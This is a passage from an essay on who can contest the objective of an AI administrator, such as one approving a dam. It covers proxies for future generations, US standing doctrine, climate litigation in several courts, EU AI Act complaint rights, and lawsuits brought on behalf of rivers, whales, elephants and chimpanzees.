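Future people and animals can't remove a proxy who misrepresents them, as voters can remove a politician. As a partial answer, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that we often get good service by choosing someone who already wants what we want, instead of threatening to punish them later. Zwarthoed gives the examples of judges, professors and nannies, whose employers or appointing bodies put much of their effort into checking competence and character beforehand. Such people still owe an explanation of their actions. A proxy could publish her reasons for bringing or declining each challenge, and answer questions about them.

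The *Political Representation* entry also describes ways to restrain people who hold power without being elected. Courts can penalise them, funders can cut their budgets, and peers can criticise their work. These checks could catch a lazy or corrupt proxy. But a government that pays a proxy can also punish her for a well-founded challenge, and Israel's commissioner for future generations lasted only one parliamentary term.

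Careful selection has a further problem, which is that living people do the selecting. Zwarthoed discusses a dilemma that the philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen named after Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. If people today don't care enough about the future, we can't trust them to choose its proxies, and if they do care enough, they don't need proxies. Zwarthoed replies that having proxies in the debate may change what people care about. Goodin similarly hopes that citizens can come to treat the interests of nature and animals as their own.

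People may also care about the future in general but forget it when a particular dam would bring them jobs. A parliament could guard against its own temptation to do this by appointing a proxy before anyone proposes the dam.

None of this gives the proxy the authority of an elected government. In *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, Smith treats an unelected agency's power to constrain lawmakers as a threat to the agency's legitimacy, and recommends involving the public in its work. *Future generations in democracy* counts unequal political power and lost autonomy among the drawbacks of representing the unborn, and favours considering their interests within existing democracy. These drawbacks are serious if proxies vote on the objective or veto projects, but much smaller if proxies can only obtain reasons and force a review, since elected politicians would still decide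 what to change.

### Disagreement and borrowed politics

Future people won't all want the same thing. A century from now, families below the dam may want the state to demolish it, while people in a city that gets its water from the reservoir may want it repaired. A single proxy who announced what "the future" wants would silence one of these groups. She could still insist on a dam that doesn't collapse and enough money to repair or remove it, because both groups need those. On the rest, she could describe the disagreement, or the state could appoint several proxies to argue the different sides.

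It is harder to stop proxies from passing off their own politics as the wishes of people who can't contradict them. Setälä notes that politicians can invoke future generations for almost any cause, from keeping the environment livable to restoring an empire. An office's title doesn't prevent this. Rose (2024) reports that Hungary's ombudsman wrote of a duty to represent future generations' interests, but someone still has to decide what those interests are.

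Two proposals for reserved seats in parliament show how hard it is to choose trustees. Andrew Dobson suggested letting supporters of environmental sustainability elect representatives for future people. These voters would be highly motivated, but Kristian Skagen Ekeli objected that their range of views is too narrow. He would give every citizen a second vote to fill perhaps 5% of the seats, and let a qualified majority of the members in those seats delay a harmful law for two years or until the next election. Courts would keep ordinary parties and business lobbies from running candidates for them. Zwarthoed points out that this would give judges the final say on who may speak for future people, and so move the political dispute to the courts.

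If the dam were delayed by two years, the citizens would lose about 6 of their 100. That seems acceptable for a hearing on a loss of 1,000, but not if proxies demanded one for every project they disliked. Thompson's remedy is to give trustees a narrow mandate and have someone else judge their challenges. A proxy who objects to the dam should have to show how it harms future people, and her view of the government that proposed it shouldn't count.

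### Speaking for people who can speak

The case for proxies is much weaker for the farmers, who can say what they want. Saward warns that claiming to speak for a group can silence it, by taking over its voice or making its absence seem necessary. Suppose a charity in the capital negotiates for the farmers and accepts new wells, when they wanted the river's spring flood. The government can then say it has consulted the farmers, leaving them in a worse position than if nobody had spoken for them.

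The political theorist Anne Phillips argued that policies that others work out for excluded people, rather than with them, are unlikely to deal with all their concerns. The farmers know which fields flood and which wells turn salty. A representative who doesn't ask them may misjudge their interests, even if she cares about them a great deal.

Saward accepts that being spoken for can also help a group. Once a charity has described the farmers to the public, the farmers can use the attention to correct the description. Some people need help before they can object. Visa applicants didn't know that the Home Office had a list of suspect nationalities, and the complainants in Mozambique alleged threats from local representatives.

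A sensible rule would require a proxy to get authorisation from people who can speak for themselves before acting for them, and would let them dismiss her at any time. If fear or secrecy prevents them from authorising her, she could file a challenge to pause the deadline, then hand it over once they can take part. The farmers would then have the power over their representative that Pitkin's formal account requires. Future people and fish can't have that power, which is a reason to give their proxies narrower powers. It doesn't justify imposing on the farmers a proxy they can't authorise or dismiss.

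## Whether courts would hear a challenge to a government's aims

A proxy with a narrow mandate still needs somewhere to take her complaint. In most countries, courts already have to answer formal challenges, so it makes sense to ask who could get a hearing from a judge now. Judges routinely hear disputes about single decisions, but they are much more reluctant to hear arguments about what a government is trying to achieve. American federal courts have turned that reluctance into detailed rules.

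### The American test

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". Under the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a person has a case only if she can show three things:

1. Injury: she has suffered a concrete harm of her own, or is about to.
2. Causation: the conduct she complains of caused the harm, and not some third party's independent choice.
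3. Remedy: a ruling in her favour would probably repair the harm.

American agencies must consult the government's wildlife officials about projects that could threaten an endangered species. In the 1980s the Interior Department decided that this duty did not apply abroad, and conservation groups sued. Two of their members described what they stood to lose. Joyce Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt, where the United States was helping to overhaul the Aswan High Dam. Amy Skilbred had been to the site of the Mahaweli dam project in Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see elephants and leopards. A lawyer asked when she would go back, and she said she didn't know because of the civil war there.

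The Court held that such "some day" intentions were not an imminent injury. It also refused to grant standing to everyone who studies or works with a threatened species. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that this would let a keeper of Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo sue over a project in Sri Lanka. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, didn't find that absurd, since a keeper who can get no more elephants loses his livelihood. Two justices whose votes Scalia needed said a similar argument might succeed in another case.

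Congress had allowed "any person" to sue over a breach of the Act, but the Court said Congress can't give everyone a right to sue merely because the government has broken the law. If Congress let anyone challenge an AI administrator's objective, a federal court would likewise turn away people without an injury of their own. Congress would have to send them to another body, such as a tribunal within the executive.

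### Programmes and single acts

Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had considered a challenge to a whole programme in *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation*. The federation objected to how the government was opening public land to mining, through about 1,250 separate decisions that officials called the "land withdrawal review program". It alleged failures throughout, from missing environmental studies to an excessive interest in minerals. The Court answered "Perhaps so", but said the federation could not seek "wholesale improvement of this program by court decree" and should go to the department or Congress instead. In court, it had to challenge a particular act that harmed one of its members.

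Showing that a member used the affected land was also difficult. One member, Peterson, said she used land "in the vicinity" of an area that the government had opened to mining. The government had opened about 4,500 acres within a region of two million, and the Court would not assume that she used those acres.

In *Defenders*, Scalia and three other justices applied similar reasoning to the wildlife rule. They thought the groups should have challenged the decisions to fund particular projects. The American aid agency had supplied less than 10% of the money for Mahaweli, so the project might have gone ahead without that funding. Sheldon's paper *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1993) treats the opinion as a sharp break with the role judges had often played in environmental law. The passage on funding decisions had only four of nine votes, but lower courts still rely on the 1990 ruling.

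In a footnote to that ruling, the Court accepted that a person could challenge a specific order that applied one measure across a whole programme, once the order was final and had harmed her. An objective that a minister has signed for an AI administrator, with its weights and discount rate, looks much more like such an order than like a loose collection of decisions. Once the administrator approved the dam, the farmers downstream could try to challenge the objective through that approval.

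This gives a government a reason not to write the objective down. If the weights emerge from training data and nobody formally adopts them, the government's lawyers can say there is a programme but no order to challenge.

### Children against the discount rate

*G.B. v. USEPA* (2026), from the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit), is the recent American ruling that comes closest to a challenge to an objective. Eighteen California children sued the Environmental Protection Agency and the White House budget office over guidance, including Circular A-4, on discounting the later effects of regulations. They argued that discounting makes reductions in greenhouse gases look less valuable and so leads to weaker rules. They described houses lost to wildfire, breathing problems from smoke, and anxiety. They asked the court to declare that discounting violated their rights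 and to forbid any positive discount rate for the effects of climate pollution.

The children's claim of discrimination failed because the court found no injury. Under American constitutional law, a policy discriminates only if the government adopted it at least partly because of the harm to a group. The guidance gave economic reasons: invested money usually grows, people gain less from extra consumption as they consume more, and they generally prefer to have things sooner. The children said the last was a way of favouring adults. The court replied that children also eat in restaurants, hold jobs and own smartphones, so a preference for present consumption benefits them too.

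The economist Joseph Stiglitz submitted a statement that discounting falls disproportionately on children and future generations. The judges wrote "Perhaps," but said an unequal effect was not enough. They added in a footnote that they knew of no authority for treating children and future generations as one class.

The judges seem right that a discount rate weights outcomes by their date, not by the age of the people affected. It favours everyone alive now over everyone alive later, and a child will belong to both groups. If so, the people who lose most from discounting are those not yet born, and none of them can be a plaintiff.

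The children also argued that discounting would worsen the harm they suffered from climate change. The government conceded that at least one of them had suffered such harm, so this claim turned on causation. The Ninth Circuit set out what would have to happen:

1. The agency considers a new rule on greenhouse gases.
2. It discounts the rule's later costs and benefits.
3. It relies on the discounted figures.
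4. It therefore adopts a weaker rule than it would have done without discounting.
5. The extra emissions warm the climate and make extreme weather worse.
6. The weather harms these children.

The court thought it could only guess whether the agency would do any of the first three. The Trump administration was not planning such rules, and had told the agency not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law required it. The guidance also left much to officials' judgement, and parts of the Clean Air Act forbid the agency to consider costs. The complaint that the government had priced climate damage too low therefore failed partly because the government had decided to stop pricing it.

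The judges reasoned that a declaration would not have helped either, because it would not make the agency regulate anything. The law professor Jonathan Adler (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, points out that the court never ruled on whether discounting is lawful.

### The energy orders

The Ninth Circuit's *Lighthiser v. Trump*, decided in June 2026, concerned a broader set of aims. President Trump had signed three executive orders telling agencies to promote energy production, especially from fossil fuels. Twenty-two children and young adults said the orders violated their rights to life and liberty. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), they also objected to the government ending the National Climate Assessment and to what they called the suppression of climate science.

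The judges found causation too speculative, because agencies might have taken the same steps under other laws even without the orders. For the same reason, blocking the orders might not have prevented the harm. The judges did not decide whether the young people had suffered the kind of injury the test requires.

They also thought that no court could properly give the remedy. An injunction would have stopped the president from concluding that coal was essential to national security. A judge would have had to supervise staff cuts, research grants and the wording of government websites, and to examine officials' motives for any hidden reliance on the orders. The district judge had predicted that hearings would continue until the end of everyone's "collective lifetimes". Truthdig's *Young Climate Plaintiffs Suing Trump Aren’t Giving Up, Despite Setback* reports that he had dismissed the case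 "reluctantly".

Both rulings rely on *Juliana v. United States*, a 2020 decision of the same court. In that case, 21 young people challenged decades of federal support for fossil fuels and asked for a plan to reduce emissions. The element that failed was different in each dispute:

| What the young people challenged | Injury | Causation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal support for fossil fuels (2020) | accepted | arguable | failed |
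| Discounting, as discrimination | failed | not reached | declaration would not help |
| Discounting, as a cause of climate harm | assumed | failed | declaration would not help |
| The energy orders | not decided | failed | failed |

In August, the full court declined to rehear the energy case, Clark (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders*. Public Justice (2026), one of the groups behind the unsuccessful suit, called the ruling the first by a federal appeals court to deny judges the power to review an unconstitutional executive order. This description assumes that the orders are unconstitutional, which no court has decided. The judges chose not to make the ruling a precedent.

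Our Children's Trust, the law firm that represents the young people, makes a more practical complaint. In *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026), it objects that they must now challenge the president's energy policy one agency action at a time, while the harm grows. They have begun to do so. On 16 November 2026, 21 young people aged 1 to 27 asked another appeals court to review the repeal of most of a 2024 rule on power-plant emissions. Drugmand (2026), in *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA*, explains that they deliberately chose a single action by a single agency. If they win, the rule may come back, but the aim of producing more fossil fuel will remain.

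State courts can be more receptive because Article III does not bind them. In *Held v. Montana*, young people challenged a state law that forbade officials to consider climate effects when they reviewed projects. The law in effect fixed part of the government's objective by excluding one kind of harm. Montana's courts struck it down because the state constitution guarantees a clean and healthful environment. The case shows that judges can resolve a dispute about which harms a government considers, at least when a constitution provides a standard.

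### The dam under the American test

If the United States is the upstream state, the farmers across the border could challenge the dam in an American court. They would have a strong case on all three elements, because they would lose water, the dam would cause the loss, and an order not to build it would prevent the loss. But they would also need a law that entitles them to complain, and they would probably fail to find one. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution, so the farmers would have to rely on a statute.

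For claims under a statute, the Supreme Court also requires that the harm fall within the "zone of interests" that the statute protects. The Court gave the example of a company that transcribes an agency's hearings. If the agency unlawfully stopped holding hearings, the company would lose money but could not sue, because the duty to hold them exists for the sake of the parties. If a statute required the administrator to promote only citizens' welfare, the farmers would be in much the same position, and the clause that gives their interests no weight could also keep them from challenging it.

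Nobody alive today will suffer when the dam fails in 100 years, so nobody has an actual or imminent injury. The California children could at least point to their own burned houses. The loss of 1,000 to the people who inherit it has no plaintiff until perhaps the dam's last decades. By the 99th year, Maya could sue over postponed repairs, because the danger would be close and an order to repair the dam would remove it.

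Until then, a citizen whose house the reservoir will flood might raise the point for them. American courts have long allowed a person with standing to argue the public interest as well as her own, so she could challenge a 3% discount rate as unreasonable, though she could also accept a good price for the house and drop the case.

Automation would make causation easier to prove. The Ninth Circuit could not predict whether officials would discount the effects of a future rule, or whether they would rely on the figures if they did. An administrator that applies a 3% discount rate to every project and approves every total above zero would be predictable. A challenger could show that, if only citizens and future people count, the dam passes at 3% and fails at 2%. She would still have to wait for a proposal that harmed somebody.

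American judges will examine a weight closely once it is part of a particular decision. In 2008 the same appeals court rejected fuel-economy standards for light trucks, partly because the agency had valued reductions in carbon emissions at zero. The court thought that whatever the right figure was, it wasn't zero. A fisherman whose livelihood is at stake might use that argument against an administrator that counts unmeasured harm to the river's animals as zero.

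### Courts that have admitted more people

*Oposa v. Factoran*, a 1993 decision of the Philippine Supreme Court, is the best-known case in which a court accepted a claim on behalf of people not yet born. A group of children, acting through their parents, sued on behalf of their own and future generations to have all the country's timber licences cancelled. The court had "no difficulty" ruling that they could sue for both, reasoning that each generation has a duty to preserve nature for the next. It relied on the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology.

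An American federal court would have called this an attack on a whole programme. But the Philippine court decided only that the case could proceed, and sent it back for trial so the logging companies could defend their licences. The claimants did not pursue the case. The Filipino legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan called the result a pyrrhic victory. He argued that the passage about future generations was unnecessary, since the children could have sued in their own names, and that the case itself cancelled no licences. Justice Florentino Feliciano, who agreed with the outcome, worried at the time that the right was too vague for a trial court to apply.

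These criticisms seem right about the ruling's legal force, but the idea outlasted the case. Since 2010, the country's rules for environmental cases have let any Filipino citizen sue on behalf of others, including "generations yet unborn". The rule seems to cover unborn people of any nationality, but only a citizen can use it to sue for them, which excludes a foreigner living in Manila.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further on substance in *Neubauer*, decided in March 2021. Young people challenged the Climate Protection Act of 2019, which required emissions in 2030 to be at least 55% below 1990 levels. The court worked from an estimate of how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit. The act allowed most of that amount to be emitted by 2030, so later cuts might have to be so steep that they restricted almost every part of life. The court held that the claimants' constitutional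 freedoms protected them against having such a burden shifted to later in their lives. It told parliament to set out the reductions after 2030 in more detail. In response, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought forward the date for climate neutrality to 2045.

This was a successful challenge to an objective. The judges examined a national target and how it divided a burden over time, which is also what a discount rate does. They allowed the claim even though nearly everyone in Germany had the same grievance, because a harm shared by many people still affects each of them. But they did not admit future generations as claimants, because unborn people have no individual rights under the constitution, though the court said the state has a general duty to protect the conditions of life for them. The claimants won because they expected to be alive in the 2030s and 2040s. Under the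 same reasoning, a young person could challenge a dam that would fail in 40 years, but not one that would fail in 100.

The EU's Court of Justice reached the opposite result a day after the German decision. In *Carvalho*, families from several countries, including Kenya and Fiji, challenged the EU's 2030 climate target as too weak. The court refused to hear the case because EU legislation must affect a claimant in a way that distinguishes her from everyone else. The court did not think it was enough that climate change harms people differently. Such a rule protects broad objectives well from challenge, because the more people an objective harms, the harder it is for any one of them to meet the rule's test.

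The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg tried a compromise in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, decided in April 2024. Four older Swiss women and an association of more than 2,000 such women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, given that heatwaves are especially dangerous at their age. The court rejected the four women's individual complaints because none of them had shown that she was exposed to intense harm and had a pressing need for protection. It set that threshold very high so that it would not have to hear complaints from everyone.

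The court admitted the association, even though its members could not have qualified alone. An association can bring such a case if it is lawfully established, exists to defend people's rights against this kind of threat, and genuinely represents people within the state's jurisdiction. The court cited the sharing of burdens between generations as one reason for allowing associations to bring cases. By 16 votes to one, it found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because the country had not properly worked out how much greenhouse gas it could still emit.

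The Strasbourg judges also allowed Switzerland wide discretion over its methods, such as taxes or bans, but much less over whether to set adequate targets. American judges might find this backwards, because they are most comfortable reviewing a single permit and least comfortable reviewing the policy behind it. The Strasbourg approach is plainly better for someone who wants to challenge an AI administrator's objective.

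### People outside the territory

On the same day, the Strasbourg court dismissed *Duarte Agostinho*, a complaint by six young people in Portugal about emissions from Portugal and 32 other countries. The court rejected the complaint against Portugal because the applicants had not first tried the Portuguese courts, and the rest because the other states had no jurisdiction over them. The applicants argued that those states' emissions gave them control over the applicants' interests. The court replied that, on this argument, a state would have to answer to people almost anywhere in the world.

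Political philosophers who try to apply the all-affected principle run into the same difficulty. The court's answer is close to the all-subjected principle. The association could speak for a Bangladeshi student living in Zurich but not for her parents in Dhaka. The farmers would fail for the same reason, unless the upstream state exercised some kind of control over their land.

The German court had treated foreigners a little better. In *Neubauer*, it agreed to hear claimants living in Bangladesh and Nepal because it could not rule out that Germany's duty to protect life extended to them. It left open whether the duty did, but ruled against them. Any duty Germany owed them would have to differ from its duty at home, because it could not build flood defences or move villages in another country. They also could not use the argument that won the case, because future German restrictions would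 not apply to them.

That argument would exclude the farmers too, but the court's reason for giving foreigners weaker protection applies less well to them. Germany could neither stop climate change by itself nor protect people in Bangladesh from its effects, whereas the upstream state can protect the farmers completely by leaving the river alone. A court willing to hear people abroad would therefore have more reason to rule for the farmers than for the claimants from Bangladesh and Nepal.

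### Complaint rights in EU law

People subject to automated decisions in the EU have some rights that do not depend on citizenship. Article 85 of the AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, lets any person or organisation complain to a national supervisory authority about a breach of the Act, even if the breach did not harm them. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a ruling.

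Article 86 of the Act gives a person the right to an explanation if a decision significantly affects her and she thinks it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The body that made the decision must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article has formally applied since the same date in August, but it covers only listed high-risk uses, such as assessing benefit claims or visa applications, and the EU has postponed the main rules for those uses until 2 December 2027. Until then, a public body may be able to argue that it doesn't have to explain its decisions.

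The EU AI Act covers affected people located in the EU, regardless of nationality. If an AI system refuses a benefit to a Moroccan living in Rotterdam, she can use Article 86 to request an explanation. Her cousin in Rabat may not be able to do the same after a similar system sorts the cousin's visa application, even though visa systems are on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Article 80 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, helps with the cost of complaining by letting people authorise a non-profit organisation to bring a complaint or lawsuit about the use of their personal data. Member states may also allow such organisations to act without authorisation, and the Court of Justice confirmed in 2022 that the organisations need not name a particular victim. The regulation protects people regardless of nationality or residence, so an applicant abroad could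 turn to a European charity if an EU government misused her file. The visa applicants graded by the British streaming tool depended on a charity noticing them.

Very little of this applies to a system's objective. Under Article 86, the woman in Rotterdam can learn that her rent counted against her, but not why the state values savings above secure housing. The Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to record what a system is "designed to optimise for", which is about the closest the law comes to an objective. That record goes into technical files for the authorities, not for the people concerned. If someone complains under Article 85, an official may read the record, but mainly to check whether the maker has followed the Act's rules on matters such as data quality and human oversight.

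None of these rights covers the dam. Public works are not among the listed high-risk uses, and an administrator that works with river flows and total crop losses processes no personal data about the farmers.

### The case for keeping judges out

Judges have a serious argument for refusing to hear challenges to a government's aims. Decisions about how much coal to burn or how to weigh the future affect everyone, and voters can remove a president who decides badly but can't remove a federal judge. In *Lighthiser*, the Ninth Circuit noted that it belonged to the "unelected and politically unaccountable branch". Strict standing rules also keep a well-funded group from winning in court what it has just lost in parliament.

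The Swiss case shows what can go wrong when a court reviews a government's aims. In a 2021 referendum, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a new carbon dioxide law. Three years later the Strasbourg court ruled that the country's climate laws were inadequate. The British judge, Tim Eicke, dissented, arguing that his colleagues had gone too far, and both chambers of the Swiss parliament passed declarations saying that the country was already doing enough. Some voters had presumably opposed the law because they disliked its fuel charges, not because they wanted weak targets, but it is still uncomfortable for a foreign court to fault a framework that a people has had the chance to change.

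But the argument assumes that the people who lose out can seek a remedy through politics. In a 1983 article, Scalia, then an appeals court judge, wrote that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities from the majority, and should not tell the government how to serve the majority itself. Someone whose grievance is the same as everyone else's should therefore try to persuade other voters. The farmers have no fellow voters to persuade, and neither do people who will be born in 60 years. By Scalia's reasoning, they have a better claim to a judge's attention than a citizen who dislikes the discount rate.

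The American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely based his 1980 defence of judicial review on the idea that judges should mostly leave policy to elected politicians but step in when the political process shuts people out. Resident foreigners were an easy case for him because they cannot vote. He was writing about people under American government, and his argument becomes harder to apply the further away the outsiders live. Even so, it is hard to see why people who can't vote should have to rely on elections.

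The argument weakens further when no elected body has chosen the aims. Suppose parliament told the administrator only to "maximise public benefit", and a contractor chose the 3% rate and left out the farmers. A judge who rejects those choices overrules the contractor rather than the voters. The minister could reply that he answers to parliament for the whole system, but this is weak if he never saw the rate and no member of parliament could have asked him about it.

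A defender of strict standing can still object that judges were not elected either, so they have no mandate to change the discount rate from 3% to 2%, even if nobody had a mandate to set it at 3%. This seems right, and it is a good reason to limit what a court may order, but not to refuse to hear the case. The court could suspend the 3% rate and send the question to parliament, which would have to choose a rate openly and say whether foreigners count.

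Germany's 2019 climate Act left the government to set emission limits for the years after 2030 by regulation. In *Neubauer*, the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had to decide the limits itself, or at least give the government much firmer instructions, because choices that affect people's freedom so heavily need a public debate and a vote. The court did not set the new limits itself.

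The practical objections in *Lighthiser* would also be much weaker. The judges feared having to examine hundreds of actions and guess which ones officials had taken because of the president's orders. An AI administrator can record the objective it applied to each decision, so a court that suspended one version of an objective could identify every project that depended on it. This would not work for a system whose aims are hidden in what it has learned, unless its operators could find out what those aims were.

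Sending the objective back to parliament would help the farmers less than it would help citizens. Parliament might hold a full debate, hear evidence about the river and still vote for an objective that counts only citizens. Under the German approach, the court would then have done its job, and the farmers would need a legal rule that protected their water however parliament voted.

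## Animals, rivers and AI systems as claimants

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, the conservationists lost because they couldn't show that dams abroad would soon injure them. A claim in the name of the elephants near one of those dams, in Sri Lanka, would have met that requirement more easily, but nobody brought one. People already sue on behalf of infants, who can't speak, and companies, which have no bodies. Some lawyers and philosophers think people should also be able to sue on behalf of a river, an elephant or even a computer program.

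### A claim in the river's own name

The American law professor Christopher Stone (1972), in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, made the case for nature. USC Gould School of Law, where he taught, quotes him as "quite seriously proposing that we give legal rights to forests, oceans, rivers" and the environment as a whole. He thought that a thing holds legal rights of its own only if three conditions are met:

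1. Somebody can start a case in its name.
2. The court considers the injury to the thing itself, as well as any injury to its owner or neighbours.
3. The remedy benefits the thing.

Suppose a factory pollutes a stream. A landowner downstream can sue, but only over his own loss. If that loss is small, or the factory pays him to drop the case, the pollution continues and no money goes toward cleaning the stream. Under Stone's proposal, a court would appoint a guardian for the stream, as it does for an incapacitated adult. The guardian could claim the cost of cleaning the water, and the money would go into a fund for that work.

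Appointing a guardian for the river would close a gap in the dam case. The citizen whose house the reservoir will flood might accept payment for it and drop the challenge, but the guardian would have no house to sell and could continue.

One objection is that nobody knows what a river wants. Stone answered that he could tell when his lawn needed water more confidently than government lawyers could tell whether "the United States" wanted to appeal a case. But he could judge what the lawn needed because its owner had already decided that it should be green. A river's needs are harder to judge. A dam would turn fast, cold water into a lake, where fish that like still water would thrive. A guardian who calls this change an injury has to assume that the river ought to stay roughly as it is.

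Stone did not want nature to have every right that people have. A forest with a guardian could get a full hearing and still lose its case to the loggers.

### The dissent in Sierra Club v. Morton

Stone hurried to publish because a suitable case was already before the Supreme Court. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, had sued in 1969 to stop a ski resort that the Walt Disney Company planned in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. As Eco Jurisprudence Monitor recounts, a trial judge halted the project, but an appeals court ruled that the club had no standing. In 1972 the Supreme Court agreed, by four votes to three. The club had relied on its long interest in conservation and had not claimed that the resort would harm any of its members.

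Justice William O. Douglas, citing Stone's article in his dissent, would have let the case proceed in the valley's name, since the law already treated ships and corporations as parties to lawsuits. He thought that people who knew a place well, such as those who fished, hiked or studied there, should speak for it. Douglas was not thinking about foreigners, but by his test the farmers downstream of the dam might be good spokesmen for the river.

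The majority's rule proved easy to satisfy. The club amended its complaint to describe members who used the valley. Disney never built the resort, and Congress added Mineral King to Sequoia National Park in 1978. American environmental groups have since sued on the basis of injuries to hikers and birdwatchers. This works when a suitable hiker exists, but the court then formally protects her view of the valley, and the animals benefit only if her interests happen to match theirs.

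### The whales' lawsuit

The only plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit case *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004) was the community of all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins. Their self-appointed lawyer sued over a Navy sonar whose pulses travel hundreds of miles underwater. He alleged that it damaged the animals' tissues and disrupted their feeding and mating. Federal rules covered the sonar in peacetime training but exempted its use in war or under heightened threat. He asked for a court order requiring the president and the secretary of defence to review the exempted uses too, by consulting wildlife officials, applying for authorisation and preparing an environmental impact statement.

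In an earlier opinion, the same court had written that the palila, an endangered Hawaiian bird, "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right." The judges now dismissed this as a rhetorical flourish. Humans had also been plaintiffs in the palila case, so the court had not needed to decide whether the bird could sue.

They did accept that Congress could let animals sue, because nothing in Article III limits plaintiffs to human beings. But Congress had not done so. The Endangered Species Act allows "any person" to sue, and its definition of a person lists individuals, companies and public bodies. The Act defines fish and wildlife separately, as the things it protects.

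The lawsuit came closer to challenging an objective than most animal cases do, because it sought to make the government consider whales in a whole class of decisions that had left them out. Human plaintiffs had more success challenging the peacetime rules. In 2003 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, won an order restricting training with the sonar in waters rich in marine life.

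### An elephant and seven chimpanzees

Justice Scalia had joked in *Defenders* about a keeper of Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo. One of the zoo's elephants at the time was Happy, later the subject of the best-known animal rights case in the United States. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, petitioned on her behalf for habeas corpus, a procedure judges use to decide whether someone's detention is lawful. The group wanted the zoo to send her to a sanctuary.

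In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals rejected the habeas corpus petition for Happy, an elephant, by five votes to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore accepted that elephants are intelligent and feel emotion, but wrote that habeas corpus protects a right to liberty that humans hold because they are human. The petition did not allege that the zoo had broken any welfare law, and it sought Happy's transfer to another enclosure, whereas habeas corpus normally leads to release. The majority feared that a ruling for Happy would draw courts into disputes about farms, laboratories and pets, with no clear rule on which species qualified or who could speak for them. It thought a legislature should decide these questions.

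Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, pointed out that judges had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property, and to remove women and children from abusive homes. He would have weighed the elephant Happy's interest in leaving the zoo against what the zoo and the public gained from confining her. That gain looked small, since the zoo had already decided to close its elephant programme. Judge Jenny Rivera, also dissenting, thought that any autonomous animal should be able to challenge an unjust captivity. The majority called the comparison with slaves and abused women "odious". Both dissenters knew the comparison risked demeaning people, and said they were describing how flexible habeas corpus had been.

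The majority made a stronger point when it asked about cows, pigs and chickens, which farmers keep in much tighter confinement than Happy's. Wilson replied that courts routinely limit how far a principle extends by deciding one case at a time. He added that judges freed very few enslaved people in England in the year after the 1772 ruling for James Somerset. That is a fair answer to the worry that one ruling would lead to too many others, but it also shows how little habeas corpus can do about a whole system of confinement.

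In Michigan, the same group went to court on behalf of seven chimpanzees at a family zoo. CBS News' *Chimpanzees don't have human rights, must stay in Michigan zoo, court rules* reports that in October 2025 the state's Court of Appeals found no exception for intelligent animals, and thought such an exception would have "no natural stopping point". On 17 July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined in a single sentence to hear an appeal (*Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, 2026). The refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in place without endorsing its reasons.

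Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented. The lower court had relied on William Blackstone, an 18th-century English jurist who read the Book of Genesis as giving mankind "despotic dominion" over the external world, including animals. Welch doubted that his reading should govern Michigan law, and noted that he had added the word "despotic" to the biblical text. She wanted the court to consider whether newer knowledge of chimpanzees should change who can use habeas corpus. She did not conclude that chimpanzees are legal persons, as the Nonhuman Rights Project acknowledges in *The Importance of Dissent Part II*. The group filed its *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) on 6 August.

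Welch also retold a story from the group's application about Bruno, a chimpanzee in a research laboratory who had learned some American Sign Language. When a visiting scientist asked his name, Bruno signed "key out" and then kept signing "out". One anecdote can't show how much he understood, but it suggests that an animal can sometimes state a grievance without a proxy having to guess it. Bruno's grievance was about his cage, though, and he could not have objected to the research policy that put him there.

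Habeas corpus has the same limit. Even if Happy had won, the judge would have examined only her confinement by one zoo. The fish in the dammed river are not in anyone's custody, so a guardian could not use the procedure on their behalf, let alone use it to dispute the zero weight that the administrator gives their losses.

### Whether rights require duties

Both state courts relied on the idea that legal rights belong to those who can also bear legal duties. The simplest version of this argument is that people gain rights by agreeing to obey the law, so animals have no rights because they can't agree to anything.

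Infants can't agree either, and Welch objected that the argument would exclude people who can't make decisions because of age or infirmity. Wilson made the same objection in New York. Some adults with profound disabilities will never bear duties, so it isn't enough to reply that infants will grow up to bear them. The New York majority argued instead that the human species as a whole can accept duties, even if some members can't. Wilson thought this was inconsistent with the idea of a contract, because a contract binds those who consent to it and nobody can consent for a species.

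A better reason to grant rights to all humans as a class is that people then don't have to pass an intelligence test before a court will hear them. The majority was right to fear such tests, but that is only a reason to include every human and doesn't show that nonhumans should be excluded.

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes legal personhood from legal agency, two ideas that the argument combines. Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights or duties. Legal agency is the ability to change them by one's own actions, for example by signing a contract. A newborn has legal personhood but not legal agency. An animal could be in the same position, with a guardian to act for it.

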